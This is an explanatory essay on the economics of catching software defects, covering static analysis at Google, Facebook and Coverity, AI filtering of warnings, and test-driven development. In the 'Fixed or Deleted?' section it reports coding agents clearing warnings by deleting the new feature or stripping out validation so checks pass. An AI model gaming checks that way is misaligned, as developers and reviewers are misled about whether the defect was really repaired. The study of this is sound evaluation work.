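The kind of defect affects `d`. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025), a review of earlier studies, found that researchers reported functional and stability bugs most often. A functional bug makes code do the wrong thing, like a discount function that takes off ten dollars instead of ten percent. Linters and type checkers usually miss such bugs.

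### Who pays when a defect ships

Public code repositories rarely record the loss a defect caused, so there is much less evidence on `L` than on `p`. Agents may be reducing the loss from some defects by repairing them. Of the repairs to agents' pull requests that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues confirmed, 69.6% came from the same agent that wrote the original change. If an agent can fix a broken button in a few minutes, a team has less reason to prevent broken buttons, but no later fix can undo a leak of customer data.

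Xia and Miller found that human developers made more than half of the bug fixes to agents' lines. They also found that when the agent-written share of a project's code was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a human commit in the following month was a correction were about 9% higher. Some of these developers are presumably fixing code that a colleague requested, so a colleague who skips the check leaves some of the resulting work to others.

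Finding the cause of a failure can take longer than fixing it. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes a survey for the software company Undo, which found that coding agents had moved the main bottleneck from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. Undo sells tools for tracing the causes of failures, so the result needs independent confirmation. Other defects stay in the code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study in which 22.7% of the static-analysis problems that agents introduced remained in the latest version of the project.

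An older American estimate gives some idea of `s`. *The Economic Impacts of Inadequate Infrastructure for Software Testing* (2002), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), estimates that poor software testing cost the US economy $59.5 billion a year, of which better testing could feasibly save $22.2 billion. The national figure is rough. The study collected data on only two groups of industries, transportation equipment and financial services, whose costs came to $5.85 billion, and assumed similar costs per employee elsewhere.

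ThinkAdvisor's *Software Bugs Cost Billions Annually* (2002) reports that users bore more than half of the national cost of software bugs, and developers and vendors bore the rest. In financial services, the developers' share was higher, at about 75%. These shares are for whole companies, and an individual team or developer would bear less, because a company's losses rarely come out of the budget of the team that caused them.

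The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann, in *Prediction* (2025), describes bugs as a negative externality, a cost that falls on people outside the decision. In the online shop, who bears the loss depends on the bug. If the discount function prices an order below zero, the shop loses the money and wants the bug fixed quickly. If the function overcharges every customer by two dollars, the customers lose the money, many of them won't notice, and the shop gains until somebody complains. If the checkout page leaks card numbers, customers and their banks bear much of the loss. The shop might run a check for the first bug and skip an equally cheap check for the other two, unless legal liability or the fear of losing customers raised its own expected loss.

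### Why prevention spreads slowly

Even people who would bear the whole loss may undervalue a check, because its benefit is that something bad doesn't happen. Rogers (2002), in *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, calls such measures preventive innovations, which people adopt now to avoid an unwanted event later or make it less likely. He attributes their slow spread partly to delayed rewards. Wynn, Williams and colleagues (2012), in *Preventive Adoption of Information Security Behaviors*, add that nobody can be sure the event would have happened without the precaution, and that the precaution may cost nearly as much as the loss.

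In the invented example, the check catches a defect in 0.6% of changes, or one in 167. A developer making five changes a week would go about eight months between catches and handle about 83 false alarms in the meantime. When nothing breaks, the developer can't tell whether the check is working or the code was fine all along. Even a catch doesn't look like $5,000 saved, because the developer sees a small bug to fix and not the outage it would have caused.

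Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* (2003) describes a two-year campaign to persuade the 200 families of a Peruvian village to boil their drinking water. A health worker visited every home several times and 21 of them at least 15 times, but only 11 families began boiling their water. Some villagers did not believe in germs they could not see, and local custom held that only sick people should drink boiled water. Rogers blamed the failure mainly on this custom, so invisible benefits were only part of the problem.

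Good evidence doesn't always lead to quick adoption. Rogers also describes an English sea captain who gave lemon juice to the sailors on one of his four ships in 1601. Those sailors stayed healthy, while 110 of the 278 men on the other three ships had died of scurvy by the halfway point of the voyage. The British Navy did not adopt citrus juice until 1795. Other remedies had their own supporters, and the naval physician who repeated the experiment in 1747 was not prominent enough to get much attention.

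People do sometimes find prevention attractive. Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen (2023), in *Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations*, surveyed 284 people in Finland about renting a solar panel or buying solar electricity. They found that the preventive side of solar power, mainly its effect on climate change, was the strongest factor in favor, although they had expected it to put people off. But the survey measured people's intentions, and it ran on an electricity company's website, where visitors may have been more interested than most.

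Software developers seem to follow one another's example. In *Quantifying Developers’ Adoption of Security Tools*, Witschey, Zielinska and colleagues surveyed developers at 14 companies and on five mailing lists for users of security tools. They chose these tools partly because they are a preventive innovation, one adopted to avoid a future problem. The strongest predictor of whether developers used the tools was whether they could see their peers using them. A colleague running a scanner is easier to see than an attack that was prevented. The survey can't show whether developers saw their peers using a tool before they adopted it, though, since people who already use a tool may be more likely to notice others doing so.

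Developers who worked on products where security was important were not much more likely to use security tools than other developers, according to NC State's summary of the research, *Researchers Tackle Issues Surrounding Security Tools for Software Developers*. This fits poorly with the inequality, in which a larger `L` should make a check more attractive. Having a boss who expected them to use the tools made more difference.

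## Friction and false alarms: how static analysis came into daily use

Static analysis takes little effort to run and needs no test cases or specification, yet developers ignored it for years, even at companies with good tools. In terms of the cost inequality, the problem was the number of false alarms and the time each one took. Both depended heavily on where and when a warning appeared.

### Three failed attempts at Google

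FindBugs searches compiled Java programs for patterns that usually indicate a mistake. Google tried three times to bring it into its engineers' daily work. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018), an article by Google engineers, describes what went wrong each time.

In 2006, Google began running FindBugs every night on all its code and listing the results on a dashboard. The tool found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers looked at them. They had to leave their usual work to open the dashboard, and it mixed new problems with old ones.

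A small team then sorted the nightly warnings by hand and filed bug reports for the most important. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers took part in a Google "Fixit" week, reviewing 3,954 of 9,473 warnings. They filed bug reports for 1,746 and fixed 640, or 16% of those they reviewed. Many of the warnings pointed to real bugs, but a large share of these weren't important enough to fix. Sorting warnings by hand was also too much work to sustain at Google's size.

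The team last tried posting FindBugs warnings as comments on each proposed change during code review. The warnings reached the right person at a good time, but Google dropped the comments in 2011, when it replaced its review tool. Developers had lost confidence because too many comments weren't worth acting on. Developers could also hide warnings individually, so two people looking at the same change might see different ones. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) adds that the comments sometimes arrived late or out of date. In 2014, only 35 developers at Google ran FindBugs from the command line, and 20 of them did so only once.

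The dashboard and the Fixit week failed partly because they dealt with code that was already in use. The review comments avoided that problem but still failed, so good placement was not enough.

### What worked: compiler errors and better review comments

Meanwhile, the engineers who maintained Google's C++ compiler had noticed that developers ignored its warnings, so they made each new check an error, which stops the program from building. Before turning on a check, they ran it on all of Google's code and automatically fixed the existing mistakes, which would otherwise have broken every project that contained them.

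Google did the same for Java with a tool called Error Prone. Its first check concerned a common function that stops a program when a value is missing. The programmer gives the function the value and then an error message, but some programmers swapped the two:

```java
checkNotNull(uid, "uid was null");   // correct
checkNotNull("uid was null", uid);   // always passes
```

The second line checks whether the message is missing, but the message is never missing. The Error Prone team generated a fix for every case and sent each one to the team that owned the code. Once the owners had approved all the fixes, the mistake became a compiler error. In a survey of developers who had received such fixes, 57% were happy to get them, 41% were neutral and 2% were unhappy.

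Google has strict requirements for these errors. Developers must be able to understand the problem and fix it easily, the check must never stop correct code, and it must concern correctness, not style. According to Sadowski and colleagues, the check must also add less than 5% to compile time.

Developers took problems more seriously when they saw them early. They considered 74% of compiler-reported problems real, compared with 21% of those found in checked-in code. The Google engineers explain that testing and review have usually caught the harmful mistakes by the time code is checked in. Developers may also doubt that code has a fault when it has seemed to work for months.

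Many useful checks cannot meet the standard for compiler errors. Google shows their results during code review through its Tricorder system, which was analyzing about 50,000 changes a day by January 2018. Each check must keep its effective false positives, the warnings that developers see but don't act on, below 10%. One of the engineers chose this limit "somewhat arbitrarily", but it seemed to suit developers. By default, most checks report only on lines that the change touches. Many warnings come with a fix that the change's author can apply with one click.

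Reviewers see the warnings too, and can click "Please fix" to ask the author to deal with one. Authors and reviewers can also click "Not useful", which starts a bug report to the team that owns the check. Google tracks the results for each set of checks:

```
not-useful rate = Not useful / (Not useful + Please fix + Apply fix)
```

If the rate of "Not useful" clicks reaches 10%, Google puts the checks on probation and their owner has to show progress. Google may switch them off immediately if the rate exceeds 25%. In January 2018, Tricorder received about 250 "Not useful" clicks a day, compared with 5,000 clicks on "Please fix" and 3,000 to apply a fix, so its overall rate was about 3%.

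Complaints often led to simple fixes. For one set of checks, 75% of the bug reports came from developers who had misread the message, and clearer wording or a link to documentation solved the problem. Google also removed the personal settings that let developers hide warnings. Complaints rose at once and revealed that a C++ checker had been running on Objective-C files. Developers had been hiding its useless results without telling anyone.

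The not-useful rate misses developers who ignore a warning without clicking anything, and Google could not measure how many warnings developers looked at. Changes in the code are better evidence. After Tricorder began to flag one redundant operation in C++, the number of cases in Google's code fell sharply as developers stopped writing new ones and cleaned up old ones. For checks with more complicated fixes, the number of cases usually stopped rising but didn't fall.

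### The same tool in two places at Facebook

Google mostly uses simple checks that look at one function at a time. Facebook wanted to find bugs that involve several functions, such as when one function returns a missing value and another, several calls away, tries to use it. It uses a tool called Infer to look for these bugs in its mobile apps and some of its server code. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) describes what happened when the company moved Infer's reports from a nightly list to code review.

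At first, Infer ran once a night on the whole Facebook app for Android. Its engineers went through the results and assigned 20 to 30 problems to the developers they thought best able to solve them. Almost none of the developers acted on the reports, although the engineers believed that fewer than 20% were false. The engineers then set Infer to comment on each change during code review, reporting only problems that the change introduced. Developers fixed more than 70% of these problems.

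Few problems were assigned, but chance can't explain the result. Even if developers had fixed 2 of 20, the true fix rate would probably have been no higher than about 30%. Google's Fixit week involved far more warnings and had a similar result. Engineers fixed only 16% of the warnings they reviewed, even with time set aside for the work.

The comparison shows that Infer's accuracy was not the main obstacle, because the analysis stayed the same when its reports moved to code review. It doesn't show which part of the move made the difference. The reports arrived earlier, went to the person who had just written the code and appeared where a colleague could see them. They also concerned new code, and a new bug is more likely to matter than one that has survived months of use. Facebook counted a report as fixed if a code change made it disappear, though the change may not always have repaired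 the bug correctly.

Facebook's developers said that dealing with a report on unrelated code forced them to drop the problem they were working on, whereas during review they were already thinking about the code in question. They also said the nightly reports often seemed irrelevant, because the person who caused the bug might have moved to other work or left the company. Speed matters for the same reasons. Infer usually takes 15 to 20 minutes to check a change, and Facebook's engineers thought an hour could be too late.

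Developers will tolerate a lower fix rate when the bugs are hard to find by other means. Infer's checker for data races, in which two parts of a program use the same memory at once and at least one of them changes it, had a fix rate of only about 50%. Developers said they still valued it because such bugs are hard to track down. The checker led to more than 2,500 fixes in a year and helped them convert the Android app to run several tasks at once.

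Lists of warnings can also work if reading them is somebody's job. Facebook's security tool, Zoncolan, checks more than 100 million lines of code in under 30 minutes. It comments directly on a change only for types of warning that have proved reliable. Less certain warnings go to the security engineer on duty, and the rest go on a list that security engineers search during their reviews. Zoncolan detected 43.3% of the company's severe security bugs. In six months, it caught 211 severe problems in proposed changes and another 122 in existing code.

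### Why people dismiss correct warnings

Google and Facebook built tools for their own staff, but Coverity had to persuade outside customers. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010), its founders' account, is mostly about people. The company began selling a bug-finding tool in 2002 and had about 700 customers by the end of 2009.

Coverity's customers tended to ignore its tool when more than 30% of the warnings were false. They also became quicker to label complicated but correct warnings as false, which lowered their trust further. Coverity aimed to keep false warnings below 20% in its established checks, but found that the first few warnings mattered more than the average. If the first three or so were wrong, customers dismissed the tool. An obviously silly warning could also embarrass whoever had argued for buying the tool.

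Better technology could not solve this, because customers called correct warnings false when they didn't understand them. One programmer wrongly insisted that C allows a program to write one position past the end of an array. Coverity dropped some checks because their results were too hard to explain. For years these included checks for concurrency errors, which Facebook's developers later valued Infer for finding. Facebook had analysis experts working alongside its programmers, whereas Coverity often had a single sales visit.

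Some customers understood the warning and did not care. Shown an error that could crash their software, they shrugged and said, "Oh, it'll crash. We'll get a call." Bessey and colleagues explain that developers often ignore bugs that cause them no pain. A build engineer often ran Coverity's tool. The engineer's job was to make sure that every program in the nightly build finished without an error, and the tool was one more program that could fail.

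Managers sometimes resisted improvements to Coverity's tool because a better version could raise their error counts. At one company, version 2.4 found about 2,400 errors, and the staff fixed about 1,200 of them. After an upgrade to version 3.6, the count rose to 3,600. The manager was furious that the upgrade had wiped out the visible progress and that the old version had missed so many errors. A manager who earns a bonus for reducing the number of bugs has good reason to avoid a better tool. Some companies never upgraded, and others refused to upgrade before a release, when finding bugs would have helped most. Coverity responded by trying to keep changes in its results below 5% per release, which meant giving up some better methods of analysis.

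Customers with thousands of warnings usually recorded the old ones and fixed only the new ones. Many companies arrived at this practice independently, and Google and Facebook later built a similar one into code review.

### What developers say they want

For *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, Christakis and Bird (2016) sent a survey to 2,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers and received 375 replies. The most common complaint was that the wrong checks were on by default, followed by poorly written messages and too many false alarms. Ninety percent of respondents would accept a tool if up to 5% of its warnings were false, 47% would accept up to 15%, and 24% would accept 20%.

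These limits are close to the ones Google and Coverity chose, but developers' statements are an uncertain guide to their behavior. They preferred by a wide margin to see warnings in their code editor. Build output came second and code review third, although Google and Facebook had their greatest success with code review. Developers were almost evenly split between wanting fewer false alarms, even if the tool missed some real bugs (49.3%), and wanting to find more bugs (50.7%).

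Developers also gave low priority to detecting the bugs that caused the most harm. Christakis and Bird classified 256 serious incidents in Microsoft's online services, and 65% were reliability errors. In the survey, developers ranked reliability ninth among the types of problem they wanted tools to detect, and security first. They may have doubted that a tool could find reliability errors, since only 30% thought one could have caught those they had encountered.

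### AI that filters the warnings

Static analysis tools raise many false alarms because they follow data less precisely than a person would. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) gives an example from the OWASP Benchmark, a set of small Java programs for testing security scanners. One program stores a user's text under one label and a fixed, harmless word under another, then runs a system command that includes the harmless word. A careful reader can see that the user's text never reaches the command, but two popular scanners report a danger because they don't track which label the word came from.

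Coding agents can now do this reading. In the benchmark, at least one of four scanners raised a warning on more than 92% of the harmless programs, and that figure fell to 6.3% after the best agent checked the warnings. Xiong and Zhang also tested warnings on C and C++ code published after the model's training, so the model could not have memorized it. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4 identified 95.5% of the false alarms, compared with 36.4% when the same model answered a single prompt. Most of the gain came from letting the agent look through other files and work in several steps. Weaker models gained much less.

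Wrongly dismissing a warning is more dangerous than wrongly keeping one, because it hides a real bug. Dismissing a warning is also harder to justify than confirming it, because one failing run proves that a bug exists, but a warning is false only if no possible run can fail. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) tests a method in which an AI model gathers the relevant code and sets up the conditions for a precise analyzer, which then decides whether the error is possible. On 200 warnings about Android device drivers, 40 of them confirmed bugs, this method removed 48.8% to 63.8% of the false alarms and no real bugs. When the AI made the final decision instead, every model tested missed confirmed bugs.

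The best evidence from a company comes from *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a study of the advertising division of Tencent, a large Chinese technology company. Tencent's own analyzer scans every change, and developers have to inspect every alarm. When a developer dismisses one, a second person checks the decision. Five staff members estimated that each inspection takes about ten minutes. Of the 433 alarms in the study, 328 (76%) were false, far above the level at which Coverity's customers stopped paying attention. Tencent's developers keep reading the alarms because company rules require it, but the rules don't reduce the time each inspection takes.

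Du and colleagues tested several AI filters on these alarms. The best method combined a language model with information about which paths through the code were possible. It removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms and, depending on the model, kept 75% to 88% of the real bugs. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4, which kept the most real bugs.

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
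| Alarms to inspect | 433 | 111 |
| Real bugs among them | 105 | 92 |
| False alarms among them | 328 (76%) | 19 (17%) |
| Inspection time | about 127 hours | about 22 hours |
| Real bugs hidden | 0 | 13 |

The filter would save about 105 hours of work, cost roughly $50 to run, and bring false alarms down to a level that Coverity considered acceptable. At $100 an hour and $5,000 per shipped bug, as in the invented example, it would lose money if more than about one in six of the 13 bugs it hides reached users. Du and colleagues suggest using the filter in place of one round of inspection, which would keep a person involved. They used models from 2025 and earlier, and newer ones may hide fewer bugs.

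People can also use what they learn from false alarms to repair the tool's rules. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) did this for CodeQL, a security scanner. The revised rules removed 409 of 500 false alarms and still caught seven of eight real vulnerabilities. Eight is too few to show how many real bugs such revisions would make the tool miss. But a rule gives the same answer every time, unlike a model's judgment, and developers can read it.

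### AI that writes the fixes

A warning that comes with a fix takes less effort to act on, so Google attaches fixes where it can. AI can write fixes that a preset rule could not. *BitsAI-Fix* (Li, Long et al., 2025) describes a system at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. For each linter warning, the system gathers the surrounding code, uses a specially trained model to write a small fix, and runs the linter again. If the warning remains, it tries up to three more times. The developer sees the fix in the proposed change and can accept, reject or edit it.

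More than 5,000 engineers had used the system, and it had resolved over 12,000 problems with an accuracy of about 85%. This is a respectable result, but it is only two or three problems per engineer. A fix that passes the linter can also still be wrong. Li and colleagues found that a model trained to pass compiler and linter checks tended to write changes that passed both but were incorrect, so they also trained it on fixes that developers had accepted.

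*CodeCureAgent* (2025) uses stricter checks. One agent decides whether a warning is real, and a second fixes or suppresses it. The system accepts a fix only if the project still builds, the warning disappears, no new warnings appear, and the existing tests pass. This is safer where a project has good tests, but it doesn't help much with code that the tests never run.

### Do agents heed the warnings that people ignored?

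Unlike developers, coding agents don't lose their train of thought when an old warning interrupts them, and they aren't motivated by what colleagues think of them. The evidence so far suggests that agents act on nearly every warning when told to, but sometimes in ways a developer would not want.

In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) tested this with 25 proposed changes to open-source projects, containing 31 deliberate defects. Most of the defects broke a rule of the project, such as a ban on printing messages from certain parts of the program. Three Claude models of different sizes worked on each change five times. In one set of runs, the agent had to review the change and fix any problems it found. In another, it received a list of problems from a checker, with the location of each and a description of what a repair should achieve.

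| Model | Repaired without the list | Repaired with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 (small) | 26% | 69% |
| Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | 46% | 90% |
| Fable 5.1 (large) | 45% | 93% |

A repair counts in these figures only if the code compiled and the new feature was still there. The medium model with the list did twice as well as the large model without it, at about a fifth of the cost. The agents had no compiler during the experiment, so they would probably do better in normal use.

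The checker found all 31 planted defects, while nine free tools with standard settings found only eight between them. Wynter's company sells the checker and its team planted the defects, so the size of the improvement needs independent confirmation. The comparison favors a product designed for project rules, but it also points to a limit of free tools, which cannot check a project's private rules until somebody writes them down. At Microsoft, only about a third of developers used custom rules or considered them important.

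Agents often cleared a warning by deleting the code that caused it. Without the checker, the large model removed the new feature in 44 of 125 runs. The checker's list reduced this to zero, but only because the checker also reported deleted files. With that report switched off, the model removed the feature in 17 runs. Facebook's method counts a report as fixed when it disappears, so these deletions would have counted as successes. Some agents also got around the stricter check by keeping a file but removing the validation step that broke the rule.

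A list of warnings can also narrow an agent's attention. In one change, four calls to a function lacked a newly required value, and the checker reported only one of them. In four of its five runs, the small model fixed only that call. Without the list, it fixed the whole problem every time.

False alarms may do more harm with agents than with people. A developer who distrusts a warning usually leaves the code alone, whereas an agent may change correct code to clear it. Wynter didn't test false warnings, but when the agents reviewed five changes that had no defects, they edited the code in 64% to 100% of runs. Fixing a warning in working code can introduce a new bug, as Google points out, and somebody still has to review the edit. Agents make it easier to work through a backlog like Google's 9,473 warnings, but the warnings still need to be accurate.

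Agents are much less reliable when a rule exists only as a written instruction. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026) examined logging in 4,550 agent pull requests. Logging records what a program does so that people can later trace a failure. Agents ignored explicit logging instructions 67% of the time, and humans made 72.5% of the later repairs to the logging code. The study recommends enforcing such rules with linters that run automatically on each change, much as Google's compiler team did after developers ignored its warnings.

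## Skill and discipline: why test-driven development stayed a minority practice

Test-driven development (TDD) is a rule about the order in which people work. A linter can't enforce it the way it can enforce a rule about logging, because the finished code doesn't show whether developers followed it. They have to keep to it voluntarily, many times a day, and few do, although universities teach TDD and well-known programmers have recommended it for two decades.

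### One turn of the cycle

The online shop's discount function still gives a negative price for the code SAVE200. A developer who fixes this with TDD first runs the existing tests to make sure they pass, and then writes a new one:

```python
def test_discount_stops_at_total():
    assert apply_discount(2000, "SAVE200") == 0
```

The new test fails because the function returns -2000. Programmers call this stage "red", after the color many testing tools use for failures. The failure is useful, since a test that passes before the fix cannot be testing the fix. If the developer had typed SAVE100 by accident, the test would have passed immediately, revealing the mistake.

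In the "green" stage, the developer writes just enough code to make the test pass:

```python
def apply_discount(total, code):
    percent = min(int(code.removeprefix("SAVE")), 100)
    return total - total * percent // 100
```

Once all the tests pass, the developer refactors, improving the structure of the code without changing what it does. Here, they might move the line that reads the percentage into its own function. If the tests still pass, the cycle is over, and the next one can deal with customers who type SAVE without a number. Advocates recommend finishing each cycle in five or ten minutes (Baldassarre, Caivano and colleagues, 2021, *Studying Test-driven Development and its Retainment Over a Six-month Time Span*).

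Writing the test first forces the developer to decide, before writing the fix, whether the shop should make a SAVE200 order free or reject the code. Many people therefore regard TDD as a way of designing software more than a way of testing it. TDD can also feel unnatural, because developers have to decide how code will behave before they know how it will work.

In *Analyzing The Effects of Test Driven Development In GitHub*, Borle, Feghhi and colleagues trace TDD to the programmer Kent Beck, who introduced it in 1999 as part of extreme programming, a method of building software in very short rounds with little design beforehand. Beck's later book on TDD has two rules: write new code only when an automated test has failed, and remove duplication. Programmers had already worked this way in various forms for decades, according to *Test-Driven Development*, an overview published by the IEEE Computer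 Society.

### Why no merge gate can enforce it

A developer usually submits the SAVE200 fix and its test in one commit, which would look the same if they had written the fix first. Borle and colleagues point out that even separate commits don't necessarily show the order of the work, because developers can rewrite a project's history before sharing it.

A merge gate can require a change to include passing tests. It could also run the new tests on the old code to confirm that they fail there. That would catch tests that check nothing, but developers who write their tests after the code would also pass this check.

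### What monitoring found

To find out whether developers use TDD, researchers have to watch them work. In *Developer Testing in the IDE* (2019), Beller, Gousios and colleagues followed 2,443 software engineers over two and a half years, using a code editor add-on that recorded when they read, changed and ran tests. The engineers worked in Java or C# on 3,508 projects.

About half of the developers studied did no testing in the editor. Even in projects with tests that the editor could run, developers ran at least one in only 8% of sessions. In those sessions, they ran tests 15 times on average. Developers estimated that testing took 49% of their time, but it took 28%.

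TDD was much rarer than testing. Beller and colleagues looked for it using two patterns, a strict one that followed Beck's steps closely and a more lenient one.

| | Strict TDD | Lenient TDD |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who ever used it | 43 (1.7%) | 136 (5.6%) |
| Share of the developers who ran any tests | 11.8% | 37% |
| Developers who used it for more than 20% of their work | 1 | 16 |

Developers also overstated their use of TDD. They said they used it in 574 projects, but the recordings showed it in only 47 of these. Even the most committed user followed it for 69% of one session and not at all in most others.

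These figures may be too low, because the add-on didn't record tests that developers ran outside the editor, and many participants sent in little data. When Beller and colleagues kept only the active users and gave each the same weight, 6% had used strict TDD and 22% lenient TDD. But the participants were probably keener on testing than most developers. Beller, Gousios and colleagues (2015) report in *When, How, and Why Developers (Do Not) Test in Their IDEs*, a paper on an earlier stage of the project, that they emphasized testing in their publicity to attract people interested in it.

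Borle and colleagues looked for evidence of TDD in 256,572 Java projects on GitHub, archived in 2015. Only 16.1% contained any test files. 1,991 projects (0.8%) counted as strict TDD, meaning that their test files were never committed later than the code they tested and that the tests covered more than 90% of their classes. That count is generous because it includes projects whose developers wrote tests last but committed them together with the code.

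Most of these projects were also tiny. Borle and colleagues removed the smallest before comparing the rest with other projects of similar size, but the median strict TDD project that remained had nine commits and 82 lines of code. They found no significant difference in the number of bug fixes or reported problems, though they had little chance of finding a difference in projects this small.

### Does it work?

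The best-known evidence for TDD is a 2008 study of three teams at Microsoft and one at IBM, led by Nachiappan Nagappan of Microsoft. According to InfoQ's *TDD Improves Quality* (2009), the study compared each team with one that did not use TDD but worked on the same product, with the same technology and under the same higher-level manager. The TDD teams had 40% to 90% fewer defects per line of code before release, but they estimated that initial development took 15% to 35% longer.

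These effects are large, but the teams had chosen TDD themselves. Aranda (2012) reviews the study in *Realizing quality improvement through test driven development*, noting that nobody at Microsoft enforced or monitored TDD and asking whether it would have worked as well on a manager's orders. Teams that volunteer for a demanding practice may also be more careful in other ways. The study counted defects found before release, including those the other teams' testers caught, so it doesn't show how many more would have reached customers without TDD.

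The extra time that test-driven development takes is easier to notice than its benefit. In Chang's *Exploding Software-Engineering Myths* (2009), an article for Microsoft Research, Nagappan says that 35% more time on a 12-month project means another four months, "which is huge", though he expects lower maintenance costs to make up for it.

In the invented example from the discussion of costs, a change takes an eight-hour day at $100 an hour, so if TDD takes 15% more time, it adds $120. Defects cost that company at most $100 a change, because 2% of changes contain one and each costs $5,000 if it ships. TDD would lose money even if it prevented every defect, unless it also saved enough time on debugging and later changes.

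An earlier IBM case looks more favorable. *Assessing Test-Driven Development at IBM*, by Maximilien and Williams, reports that TDD cut a retail system's defect rate by about half with minimal effect on productivity. But the older system used for comparison had only ad hoc unit tests, so some of the gain may have come from testing thoroughly rather than from writing tests first.

Experiments can separate the two effects better. Fucci, Romano and colleagues (2018), in *A Longitudinal Cohort Study on the Retainment of Test-Driven Development*, gave 30 computer science students in Italy programming exercises, such as scoring a game of bowling. Each student did two exercises with TDD and two any other way they liked, with a gap of about five months in the middle. The researchers then ran hidden tests on the students' code.

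TDD had no significant effect on code quality or the students' productivity, but it led them to write significantly more tests. Baldassarre and colleagues extended the analysis and found that these tests were also better at catching faults. With only 30 students, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on quality. It also ended when the exercises did, so nobody had to change the code later, when extra tests would be most useful.

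Reviews that combine many such studies mostly find a small or moderate improvement in quality and no clear effect on productivity. Ghafari, Gross and colleagues (2020), in *Why Research on Test-Driven Development is Inconclusive?*, identify five reasons why the results conflict:

- Studies define TDD differently. Some require refactoring and others only ask for tests to come first.
- Participants are often new to it. Some professionals had only a short introduction before the experiment began.
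- The tasks are usually small exercises, even when the participants are professionals.
- Most studies start a new program, whereas developers spend much of their time changing old ones.
- Some studies compare TDD with a process that leaves testing until the end, which makes it look better than a comparison with developers who write tests shortly after each piece of code.

The last reason may be the most important. According to Borle and colleagues, an experiment that examined the elements of TDD separately found that short, steady cycles mattered most for quality and productivity, and that writing the test before the code made a negligible difference. If so, developers can get most of the benefit by writing tests soon after each small piece of code.

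### What stops developers

Causevic, Sundmark and Punnekkat (2011), in *Factors Limiting Industrial Adoption of Test Driven Development*, reviewed earlier studies and found seven barriers:

1. Development takes longer.
2. Developers have too little knowledge or experience of TDD.
3. Too little design happens before coding begins.
4. Some kinds of software and some tools don't suit it. Few tools for building graphical interfaces, for example, make it easy to write the test first.
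5. Developers lack skill in writing tests.
6. Developers don't keep to the procedure.
7. Older code gets in the way, often because it has few tests and is hard to test.

Beller and colleagues doubt that ignorance is a major reason developers don't use TDD, because it is fairly simple and many books and courses explain it. Baldassarre and colleagues summarize a one-month study of 30 professionals that supports this view. After a short practice session, the developers followed the TDD cycle 80% to 90% of the time. But only the most experienced were as productive as before. Junior developers said that refactoring and design decisions slowed them down. So the steps are easy to learn, but using them without losing speed takes skill that many developers don't have.

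Keeping to the procedure is a separate problem. Some developers told Beller and colleagues that they skip a test run when they already know the result or think the code "simply cannot be wrong." A developer under deadline pressure may reasonably decide that a short-lived program doesn't need TDD. Ghafari and colleagues cite an experiment in which beginners liked TDD less than their usual way of working. At Nokia Siemens Networks, a team that had used TDD for three years considered it unsuitable for quick fixes and hard-to-reproduce bugs.

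### Why automated test suites spread further

Automated tests became much more common than TDD. In Borle and colleagues' sample, about 20 times as many projects had test files as met the strict definition of TDD. Larger projects usually also set up continuous integration, which runs the tests on every proposed change. Borle and colleagues cite a study of 223 large, active GitHub projects, of which 92.3% had set up Travis CI, then a popular continuous integration service. Only about half of those had any recorded builds.

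TDD and continuous integration differ mainly in the discipline they require. TDD depends on a developer's willpower every few minutes, whereas somebody has to set up continuous integration only once. After that, the service runs the tests even when the developer is tired, late or sure that nothing could have broken. Skill in writing tests doesn't explain the difference in adoption, since both practices need it. Nor does setup, because a developer can start TDD with nothing more than a testing library.

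A merge gate can then make the result binding. Beller and colleagues describe how developers of the Eclipse code editor submit changes without running the interface tests, because running them would make their computers unusable for a while. A server runs the tests, and the change enters the main code only if they pass. These developers are no more disciplined than those who skip TDD, but their project doesn't rely on their discipline to get changes tested.

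Uncertainty about the benefit of TDD probably adds to the difference. A team that already runs a good test suite on every change gains little from TDD if it matters little whether the tests are written before or after the code.

### Do agents remove the barrier?

A coding agent can write a test in seconds, spares the developer tedious work and can use the common testing libraries. It should therefore reduce at least three of the seven barriers, namely the extra time, the lack of experience and the lack of skill in writing tests. Researchers have begun to study whether telling agents to write tests first improves their code.

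*TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) tested an agent on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. In one set of runs, the agent had ordinary instructions. The second set added an instruction to write tests before code. In the third, the agent also had a map showing which existing tests each file might affect, so that it could run them before finishing. The table shows how many previously passing tests the agent's changes broke.

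| | Ordinary instructions | Told to write tests first | Also given the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Tasks on which it produced a change | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Existing tests broken | 562 of 9,245 (6.1%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.9%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.8%) |
| Broken tests outside the five listed tasks | 156 | 112 | 143 |

Alonso and colleagues conclude that agents need to be told which tests to check, not how to do TDD. They call the rise in broken tests a "paradox" because an instruction meant to protect the code seemed to harm it.

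The results look less dramatic in the last row of the table, which leaves out five tasks that Alonso and colleagues list as examples of severe damage. In one of them, the agent with TDD instructions broke all 352 existing tests, compared with four under ordinary instructions. Outside these five tasks, the agent with TDD instructions broke the fewest tests. The map's advantage also comes mostly from one task, which accounts for 310 of the 407 fewer broken tests. Severe damage matters, so dropping the worst cases afterwards is not a fair way to measure an effect. But a result that depends on so few tasks might not appear again with another 100.

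The finding that the TDD instructions did not help the agent solve more tasks is firmer, but it applies to a weak agent. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open model compressed to fit on an ordinary computer, with a small context window and a limit of 15 minutes per task. With better supporting software, the same model solves about 52% of such tasks. Following a long procedure uses time and context that a small model needs to solve the problem, which may be why the agent produced fewer changes.

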